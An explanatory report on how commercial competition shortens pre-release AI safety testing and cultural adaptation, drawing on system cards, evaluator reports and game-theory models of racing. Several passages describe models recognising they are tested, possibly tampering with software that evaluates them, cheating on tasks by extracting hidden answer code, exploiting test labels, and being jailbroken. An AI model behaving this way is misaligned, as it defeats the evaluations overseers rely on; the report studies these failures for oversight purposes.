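# How commercial competition affects time for safety checks and culturally sensitive AI design

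## What happens between building an AI product and releasing it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how long to test each product and how closely to adapt it to the languages and customs of its users. A company that releases late may lose customers or investors to a rival that released earlier, so commercial competition can limit both testing and adaptation. Shortages of money, skilled staff or data can also limit this work, so a hurried release alone is not enough to identify the cause.

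A safety check is any test or review meant to find harmful behaviour in an AI product, before or after release. Culturally sensitive design means building a product so that its language, assumptions, advice and safeguards suit the people who will use it. Most of the products discussed here run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its rival, Anthropic's Claude, are familiar examples.

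### From training to release

Developers usually report their tests in a system card, which describes a model's risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, describes the steps leading to release in some detail.

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which for Opus 4.6 included public web pages up to May 2025 and conversations from users who had agreed to share them. They then train it further to act as an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

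Testing starts before training ends. Engineers save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Anthropic tested several checkpoints that had gone through safety training, several "helpful-only" ones that lacked safeguards, and the final candidate for release. Testers need the helpful-only versions because they can't measure how much a model knows about dangerous viruses if it refuses every question about them. Some checkpoints did better on biology and others on hacking or independent work, so Anthropic counted the scores of all of them in its assessment, including those of versions it never released.

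Fixed sets of test questions catch failures that somebody thought of in advance. To find others, developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the fault. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic brought in specialists on biological weapons and ran an "uplift trial", which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The model's help still contained errors serious enough to make the resulting laboratory plans fail. Before release, Anthropic's staff and some outside users who had opted in used the model in a pilot, and the company studied how it behaved in ordinary work.

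External evaluators, which are private or government bodies that did not build the model, run some of the tests. Opus 4.6 went to the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the private firms Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Evaluators normally need access to a model before its public release, and the period when they have this access is their testing window.

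An outside evaluator's findings can lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an OpenAI model that SecureBio, a specialist in biological risk, received on October 26, 2026. SecureBio asked the model to help get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. OpenAI has separate filters that block such requests, so SecureBio tested one early version with the filters off to see whether the model itself would refuse. It refused 2.1% of the time, while earlier models at the same stage had refused every time. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and the one without filters refused every request. SecureBio issued its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model to the public on November 17.

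Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault lay in a second line of defence. It still mattered because, as SecureBio points out, users may trick their way past filters and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. The repair was possible because the finding came early enough for OpenAI to change the model and for SecureBio to test it again.

Someone then has to decide on the release. At Anthropic, three specialist teams wrote a report on what Opus 4.6 could do, and a separate internal team criticised it. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Those two decided which level of protection the model needed, and Anthropic released it on that basis.

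Test scores informed the decision but did not settle it. Opus 4.6 had done so well on research tasks that the scores could no longer rule out that it had reached the next risk threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could do that job. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these cards as they appear, calls such assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good. A deadline could probably influence a judgement of this kind more easily than a decision based on a fixed pass mark. This is an inference from how the procedure works, and neither source reports a case of it.

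A developer normally publishes the system card on the day of release, but may stage the release, giving the product to a few users first and to more as evidence about it accumulates. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying subscribers over the following days. A developer can learn less in a gap of days than in a gap of months, so staging alone is little evidence of caution. Anthropic also divides access by type of user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Everybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that apply and pass a check can use Mythos, which has looser ones.

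Safety checks continue after a product is released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it acknowledged it was still developing better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on October 3, for which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Until that update, people who turned to ChatGPT in distress were using the weaker version.

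### What the newer cards change

Later cards keep this sequence but change parts of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, states that external evaluators' findings contribute to the company's risk assessment and its decision to launch. This commitment is part of a framework Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The company now also publishes its full account of catastrophic risk in separate reports, on their own schedule, so each card need only explain what the new model changes. For models that do not advance the state of the art, Anthropic says it may skip laborious studies such as uplift trials, because they would probably not change the conclusion. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the opening section of the card for the 5.2 models of November 2026. In the 5.1 card, that section covers training,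 evaluation and outside testing.

OpenAI follows a similar path and treats use by its own employees as a distinct stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research in sealed-off computer environments, then internal use under close monitoring, then public release, with procedures for incidents afterwards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment. The extra stage exists because a model that can act on a company's computers can do damage there before any customer has seen it.

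### Culturally sensitive design

Culture includes more than language. In *Global AI cultures*, Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025) use the term for the ideas, customs and social habits of a whole way of life. Like the critic Raymond Williams, they insist on the plural "cultures" because groups differ within nations as well as between them. Developers more often talk about localisation, which means adapting a product to one country or language. This may take local customs and risks into account, or only involve translating menus.

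The work has three parts, and a product can do well at one of them while failing at another.

The most visible part of culturally sensitive design is working in the user's language, which means understanding the dialect and spelling people actually use and answering fluently. Models tend to do this better in English, which Natale and colleagues trace to training text that comes mostly from English-language and Anglo-American sources. Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 card that output quality varies by language. Developers do measure performance across languages. Opus 4.6, for example, scored about 91% on a test of academic knowledge in 14 languages other than English. This is a good result and shows that the model can answer exam questions in those languages, but the test doesn't measure whether its advice would make sense to a family living where people speak them.

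Advice about a marriage, a debt or a dying parent carries assumptions about a group's norms, such as who in a family decides, what a person may say openly and which institutions deserve trust. A product can fail to respect those norms by applying one country's habits everywhere, or by assuming that everyone in a country fits a national stereotype. Natale and colleagues give the example of Japan, which outsiders often portray as having a peculiar affection for robots, although people in many countries become attached to them.

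The remaining part is recognising danger from the way local people express it. They have their own words for threats, abuse, fraud and despair, and often choose indirect ones because direct ones would bring shame or trouble.

A hypothetical case shows why this is a matter of safety as much as courtesy. Suppose people in some community rarely mention suicide directly, and a person who wants to die says she would like to go somewhere far away. Her neighbours would understand, but a chatbot takes it as a remark about travel and replies, fluently and kindly, with suggestions of quiet places by the sea. This chatbot would pass a test built from direct English statements such as "I want to kill myself". It would also pass a translation of that test into her language, because the translated statements would still be direct. To find the fault, a tester would have to know how people in that community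 express suicidal thoughts.

Cultural fit and safety overlap in such cases, but not always. A clumsy form of address endangers nobody, for example, while a model that helps a hacker is dangerous in any language. Where the two do overlap, a company that postpones its cultural work also postpones a safety check, even if it doesn't budget for that work as safety.

### What competition can reduce

Pressure to release can reduce four things this work needs. The most obvious is calendar time, the days between a testable model and the launch. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives a small example. Working "under time pressure", staff used the model to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but it warned that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand while development schedules stay compressed.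 Anthropic does not say what set the schedule, so the example is evidence of haste but does not show how much of it was due to competition.

Safety testing can lose staff and computing power even if its schedule stays the same. Five people can do less testing in two weeks than thirty can, and the computers that run safety tests could also be used to train the next model or serve customers. For one exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic needed five biologists with doctorates, an AI specialist to work with each of them, 16 hours of work on a single scenario, and independent experts to grade the results.

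Breadth is the range of dangers, languages and kinds of user that the tests cover. A company can finish on time and on budget by testing fewer of them, and readers of a system card may not notice what is missing. However, narrower testing does not prove competitive pressure. Anthropic says it sometimes omits uplift trials because it would learn little from them, which may well be right for a modest update to an older model.

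Finally, safety testing depends on the authority to delay a launch. Even testers with ample time and money may be unable to stop one if nobody who controls the date has to listen to them. At Anthropic, safety teams report and criticise, external evaluators contribute findings, and two executives make the decision. How well this kind of arrangement works depends on how willing the company's leaders are to delay a release.

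Late tests are the easiest to cut, mostly because earlier delays use up the time set aside for them. Suppose a company has announced a launch date and reserved the final four weeks for tests. If training overruns by two weeks, the company must either postpone the launch or cut half the testing. By then customers may be waiting and the advertising may be paid for, so the company can see how a delay would hurt it, but nobody knows whether the skipped tests would have found anything. Late tests are also unwelcome because finding a serious problem means fixing it and testing again.

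Some checks have to come late because they need something close to the finished product. Anthropic reports testing Mythos 5.1 both on its own and in the Claude app, where it handled harmful requests better because the app adds safety instructions to every conversation. Cultural checks are vulnerable to a rushed release for the same reason. A reviewer in Lagos or Lima can judge an early version, but the wording, filters and emergency phone numbers that local users will encounter may not exist until the last weeks before release.

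Developers can do some safety checks earlier, as Anthropic does when it tests checkpoints. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. Early checks give a company more time to act on what it finds, but they don't cover later changes. SecureBio received the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused all its requests only eleven days before the launch.

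## How long do companies test AI models before release?

Among AI models with published figures, outside evaluators usually have between three working days and three weeks to test a new model before its public release. Developers test their own models for longer because they start during training, but the length of this testing is hard to measure without a clear start date.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a testing window of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that evaluators often get much less time. However, the code binds only the companies that sign it, and because the 20-day standard covers "most" evaluations rather than all, minor updates may get shorter tests. Some of the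 testing windows below also predate the code.

Figures on testing time are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. An online list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathers many of them. Its compiler had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, made spot checks and corrections, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the original sources. Table rows marked "the list" rely only on its quotations and deserve more caution than the others. Many rows concern METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help. The weekday counts are approximate and ignore public holidays.

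| Model and release | Evaluator | Testing window | Weekdays | Share of 20 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022; length of access not given | – | – | the list |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3–9 | 5 | 25% | the list |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | 25% | the list |
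| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10–11 or 15 | 50–55% or 75% | the list |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% | the list |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Up to 5 | Up to 25% | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% | the list |
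| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 | 30% | the list |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | 15% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2–9 | 6 | 30% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | – | – | METR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | October 26 to November 13 | 15 | 75% | SecureBio |

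None of the eleven testing periods measured reached the benchmark of 20 weekdays, and the median was six, or 30% of the benchmark. The longest lasted about 15 weekdays: METR's tests of GPT-5, SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and, by METR's own figure, its tests of o3. METR may have had access to GPT-5 for longer than it spent testing it. It received its first version on July 10, 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on August 7, but it shared preliminary results on August 1, and it is unclear whether it still had access after that.

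Testing time has gone up as well as down. METR had about five weekdays with o1-preview in 2024, fifteen with GPT-5 a year later and ten with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had six with GPT-5.5 and fifteen with GPT-6.2 Astra seven months later. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's Opus models fell from about six days to three. The published figures are therefore much stronger evidence that testing is short than that it keeps getting shorter.

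### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much steeper fall in testing time. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the forthcoming o3 had only days. People involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked sufficient resources. Sources also said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

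Two of the complaints were about how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had promised to test for dangerous misuse by having specialists give a model extra training on a subject such as biology, to see how much harm someone could do with it. The newspaper found that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, weaker models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), which is bad practice if the company keeps changing the model afterwards.

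OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training and that the company followed best practice and documented what it did.

The six-month figure for GPT-4 fits the published dates, since OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. The figure for newer models fits less well, because both OpenAI and METR report that METR spent at least 15 days on o3. Other testers may have had much less time than METR, so both accounts can be true. The six months also seems to describe the whole effort on GPT-4, while METR's figure describes one organisation's work on a nearly finished model.

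Some of the fall in testing time may be harmless. In 2022 testers were still working out what to look for in a model like GPT-4, and by 2025 they had reusable question sets and software. These would shorten testing without making it worse, though they wouldn't explain why people inside the process complained about resources. The report gives more direct evidence about competition than any of the testing windows, since insiders said the hurry was because of rivals. But they spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't tell how much of the decision they saw.

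### What takes longer than three weeks

In one to three weeks, evaluators can question a model, try known tricks on it and run public benchmarks. This gives them a rough measure of its abilities and exposes obvious weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators usually can't design a new kind of test, adapt an old one, build special software for the model or repeat a test that went wrong in that time.

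A model may fail a hacking test because it cannot hack or because the testers gave it the wrong tools. To find out which, the testers have to rebuild the setup and run the test again. If they don't have time for this, they may report a dangerous model as harmless. Extra time also helps them clear a model that looked more dangerous than it was.

Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same. A bigger team could make up for some of the lost days, but not all, because testers need to see how a test failed before they can rerun it. They base their argument on reasoning and evaluators' experience. A direct test would be to give one team a week and another a month with the same model, and compare what they find.

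The closest thing to an example is Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, Apollo says it received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. The model launched on February 5. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour is weak evidence if a model may be behaving well because it thinks it is being tested. Apollo would have needed new experiments to address this problem, expected them to take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

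In its three working days with the same model, Opus 4.6, the UK institute looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. But the institute tested only a limited number of scenarios and did not examine other ways the model could cause harm. It warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when sure it would not be caught. When given a real conversation and a test, Opus 4.6 correctly identified the test 80% of the time.

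SecureBio made a similar trade-off when it tested GPT-5.5. In eight days, it ran its standard biology tests, and three experts with doctorates talked with the model for about 22 hours. They found that its refusals sometimes weakened when a request was framed as harmless. They did not systematically test jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), so they could not tell whether a determined user would get past the safeguards.

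More testing time would not solve every problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure. An extra week with the same tasks would not have resolved the discrepancy. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, which it could build between releases as well as during them.

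Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the evaluators test a version nobody will use. A window of 20 working days lasts 28 calendar days, more than a third of the time between these recent releases: Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A company could start the window earlier, but then it would have to give evaluators an unfinished model and let them check again when the model is final.

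### When the model helps to test itself

Rushing can also lower the quality of a developer's own tests. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could use such access to tamper with the tests meant to reveal those aims. For instance, it might introduce a small error that lowers its score on a dangerous skill, and a busy engineer might approve the change.

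Anthropic thought the risk was small because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have coherent harmful goals, and because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. Some of the evidence for the second reason presumably came from evaluation software that the model had helped to fix, which weakens it. The UK institute's tests provided a separate but brief check. Nobody has reported that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything, but Anthropic did document that its staff took a shortcut because they were short of time.

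The problem may have persisted. According to All Things How, a technology website, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for Opus 4.7. The review described the assessment as assembled under time pressure and based on less evidence from internal use than some earlier assessments, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

### Can a shorter test be as good?

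OpenAI's argument about automation has become stronger since 2025. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. A thousand chips could do that in a little over eight days, and ten thousand in less than one, so measuring this work in calendar days would badly underestimate it.

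Automated testing also finds real faults. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran twenty AI auditors at a time to look for bad behaviour, used a model to generate twenty new lines of inquiry from their results, and repeated this about fifty times. The tests showed that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for instructions on making illegal drugs, but occasionally answered the same requests when they contained molecular formulas or looked like advanced exam questions. A small human team would have needed a long time to try so many variations.

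But however fast the computers are, people still have to check that the tests measure what they are supposed to. In a biology test for Astra, models had to predict which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many of the five worked. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it discovered that some checkpoints had worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". It decided to retire the test, partly for that reason. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI also corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Neither error shows that Astra was unsafe.

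Automation also helps least where existing tests have become too easy, because running them faster saves time but provides no new information. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's standard hacking tests, and Anthropic concluded that its current set of hacking tests could no longer track progress.

Developers can also reasonably argue that the final window is only the end of a longer process. Anthropic's checkpoint tests are part of that process, and OpenAI's Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. This answers the charge that a company tested its model for only three days, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about independent testing, because outsiders normally arrive near the end. There are exceptions. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI as saying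 that Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on multiple checkpoints of GPT-5, though Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor.

The usefulness of testing a checkpoint depends on how much the model changes afterwards. The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final version. Testing a checkpoint is a sensible way to start early when the findings are confirmed like this, but otherwise the public has to take the developer's word that nothing important has changed.

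Some testers can also learn more than others in the same amount of time. The four private companies that attacked Astra's safeguards had worked with OpenAI on several earlier launches, and OpenAI let them see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. They could therefore look for weak points more systematically than a newcomer with an ordinary account. They found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Charnock and colleagues similarly treat time as only one part of access, along with how much of the model's inner workings evaluators can see and what the developer tells them about it.

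These replies show that the number of days is a poor measure of the effort behind a test, but time still matters for repairs. While testing GPT-5.5, the UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it sent back had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify the final protections. OpenAI reports that these protections blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks that outside red-teamers verified in separate tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

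OpenAI blames the configuration rather than the schedule, but if it had been willing to postpone the release, it could have sent a working version and waited for the result. This happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio tested again after the repair. Six hours can be enough to find a serious problem, but the developer and the evaluator need more time to fix it and check that the fix works.

### Learning from a limited release

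Some developers argue that some testing has to happen in public, because millions of users will try things that a company's own testers haven't thought of. A company that releases a product carefully may therefore find its faults sooner than one that keeps testing in private.

OpenAI now builds many of its safety tests from real conversations in which its existing models gave poor answers, so it could not have written those tests without releasing the earlier models. Its tests for self-harm and violence imitate conversations in which the danger isn't clear from any single message. The company also says that using Astra internally shaped the protections in the public release, including a system that detects actions the user didn't ask for. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't answer some questions, such as whether a model has become honest or has only become better at hiding its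 misbehaviour. To answer that, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A staged release is meant to provide these lessons with less harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from June 2026, says the company started with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and would continue testing during the preview before giving more users access. If something went wrong, relatively few people would be affected, and OpenAI could still change the safeguards.

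The argument is much weaker as a defence of releasing a product to everybody at once. By the time the company learns from a failure, someone has already suffered it, as with the people in distress who used ChatGPT before its October 2025 update. If a model can help to build a biological weapon, finding that out from an actual attack would be far too late. Even a small preview reveals only the faults its participants are likely to meet. Security companies may find a flaw in the model's hacking safeguards but will probably learn little about how it answers a frightened teenager or someone asking for help in Yoruba.

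A limited release works best for mistakes that are frequent, visible and reversible, and only if the company waits long enough between stages to act on what it finds. It also holds back a competing company's business less than other precautions do, because customers can start using the product while testing continues. That commercial benefit is a reason to ask how long each stage lasts and what would stop the next one, though it doesn't make the case for limited release wrong.

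### The windows that nobody publishes

All these comparisons are subject to selection bias. The table includes only models for which somebody disclosed a testing period, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. The bias could run in either direction. Companies that allow thorough testing have more reason to publish the details, which would make the industry look better than it is. But evaluators may be most likely to mention how long they had when it was too short, which would make the industry look worse.

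The evidence also comes from very few companies. METR lists fifteen reports on AI models between March 2023 and September 2026. It worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on twelve of them, and wrote the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement.

The gaps continue with models released since June 2026. METR describes in detail the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it received, but not how many days it had to test them. Anthropic reports that METR also tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their 5.1 successors. The UK institute had tested Mythos 5, but it was given no time to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

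OpenAI said it held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, but it didn't give the exact length of the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that some of the delay came from a general pause after OpenAI's AI systems hacked the company Hugging Face, and the rest from extra safety work. Those weeks included repairs and security improvements, so they can't go into the table as testing time.

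Governments are no more open about testing. In January 2026 a British member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

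Contracts can limit what evaluators disclose. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition METR said at the time applied to none of its other reports. The same condition later applied to its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November, and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust oversight.

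The published testing periods cover a narrow range of dangers. METR mostly tested how well models work on their own, SecureBio tested biological risks, and the UK institute spent three days testing Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. None of this work measured how long developers spend checking whether their models give sound advice in other cultures or recognise threats in other languages.

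## Why would competition make firms cut checks, and does it?

Testing windows are often short, but that alone doesn't show that competition is the reason. Many experts think competition matters a great deal. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and change their ratings. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. It tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, within five years if nobody took new precautions. As Saeri and colleagues point out, these figures are expert judgments. To test them, we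 need to know what a company would gain by cutting safety checks, and what happened in other fields when competition or time pressure increased.

### What a company gains and risks by waiting

The first company to offer a useful product can sign up customers before its competitors do, and some of those customers will build the product into their own software or get used to how it works. A later competitor has to persuade them to switch.

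Investors add to the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they needed ever better models to justify those prices. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The leading developers will have to earn a profit on that money, and Mills thinks this means outpacing their competitors. Mills, a reporter, describes the incentive based partly on interviews with industry insiders, but does not trace any particular cut in testing to an investor.

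Some of the harm from a bad release falls on people who never bought the product. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the developer may lose very little. Economists call such a cost an externality. A company that counts only its own losses will check less than it would if it also counted the patients' losses.

Buyers also have trouble judging how safe a product is. They can compare price, speed and fluency in an afternoon, but they can't observe a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Specialists struggle too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A company that spends an extra month on checks may therefore be unable to show customers that its product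 is safer. Some cultural work is also hard for buyers to judge. A clinic in Lima will notice at once if a chatbot's Spanish sounds foreign, but may take years to notice that it misses the indirect phrases local patients use to describe abuse.

Companies also have less obvious reasons to do too little safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety research is expensive and that much of its benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for it. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in concluding that insurance would help, but both arguments are standard economics.

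### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are about to release similar products. The first to launch earns 100 and the second earns 40. If they launch together, each earns 70. Each firm can run a full check, or a short one that lets it launch sooner. A full check removes all risk of a serious failure. A short check leaves a 10% chance of a failure that costs the firm 50 and outsiders 300, so on average it costs the firm 5 and outsiders 30.

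The table shows what a firm can expect to earn, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| The firm's choice | If the rival runs a full check | If the rival runs a short check |
|---|---|---|
| Full check | 70 | 40 |
| Short check | 95 | 65 |

If the rival runs a full check, the firm earns 95 with a short check and 70 with a full one. If the rival runs a short check, the firm earns 65 with a short check and 40 with a full one. A short check pays better in both cases, so both firms choose it and earn 65 each. Each would have earned 70 if both had run full checks.

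Outsiders lose 60 on average when both firms shorten their checks, so the total value to everybody is 130 − 60 = 70, compared with 140 if both had tested fully. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or badly informed. Each may want both of them to slow down, but a promise to do so is unreliable when breaking it raises a firm's earnings from 70 to 95.

The result depends on the numbers. Rushing earns a firm an extra 30 in revenue, whether it moves the firm from a tie to first place or from second place to a tie. Rushed checks lead to failure 10% of the time, so the firm will stop rushing if a failure costs it more than 300. If courts made the firm pay for all the harm it caused, a failure would cost 50 + 300 = 350. A short check would then earn 65 against a rival that does a full check and 35 against one that rushes, while a full check would still earn 70 and 40. Both firms would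 choose full checks without needing to trust each other.

Mills reports that many supporters of rapid AI development, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe. The game shows why this could work, but also how easily it could fail. Suppose victims can prove their case only half the time. The firm then expects to pay 50 + 150 = 200 for a failure, so it still rushes. Victims would have to succeed more than five times in six to deter it. Or suppose the firm has only 200 in assets. A court can order it to pay 350, but it will go bankrupt after paying 200, so it has no reason to worry about the rest. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof", and Trout treats this as one of the main reasons why liability may not produce enough care. The prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect.

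Competition is also only one reason for haste in this example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: discounting (money now is worth more than money later), harm to others, and the contest for the prize. A firm with no rivals could still rush because of the first two. Suppose a full check would cost a monopolist 6 in interest and sales lost while it waits, and a short check would cost it 5 in expected failures. It will choose the short check. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may be in this position even if nobody else is close to launching.

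Competition puts the most pressure on checks when arriving slightly earlier brings a much larger reward. If the rewards were closer, with the first firm earning 74 and the second 66, winning the race would add only 4 to a firm's revenue, less than the expected cost of a failure. Both firms would then test fully, even though they still competed for the same customers.

### Races to build a very powerful AI

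Much of the theory is about an extreme version of this contest, in which the first team to finish gains a huge advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of it.

In one model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

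A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. "Enmity" is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At zero enmity, a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, while at full enmity, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when the safety level equals the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. With a maximum skill of 1, full enmity and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. With five teams, the level falls to 0.2.

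The table gives the probability of a disaster, calculated from their formulas for a maximum skill of 2.

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

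More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so can information about each other's skill. A team that doesn't know where it stands tends to play safe, because cutting precautions may be an unnecessary risk. Once all the teams know each other's skill, the leader drops its precautions if the second team is close behind.

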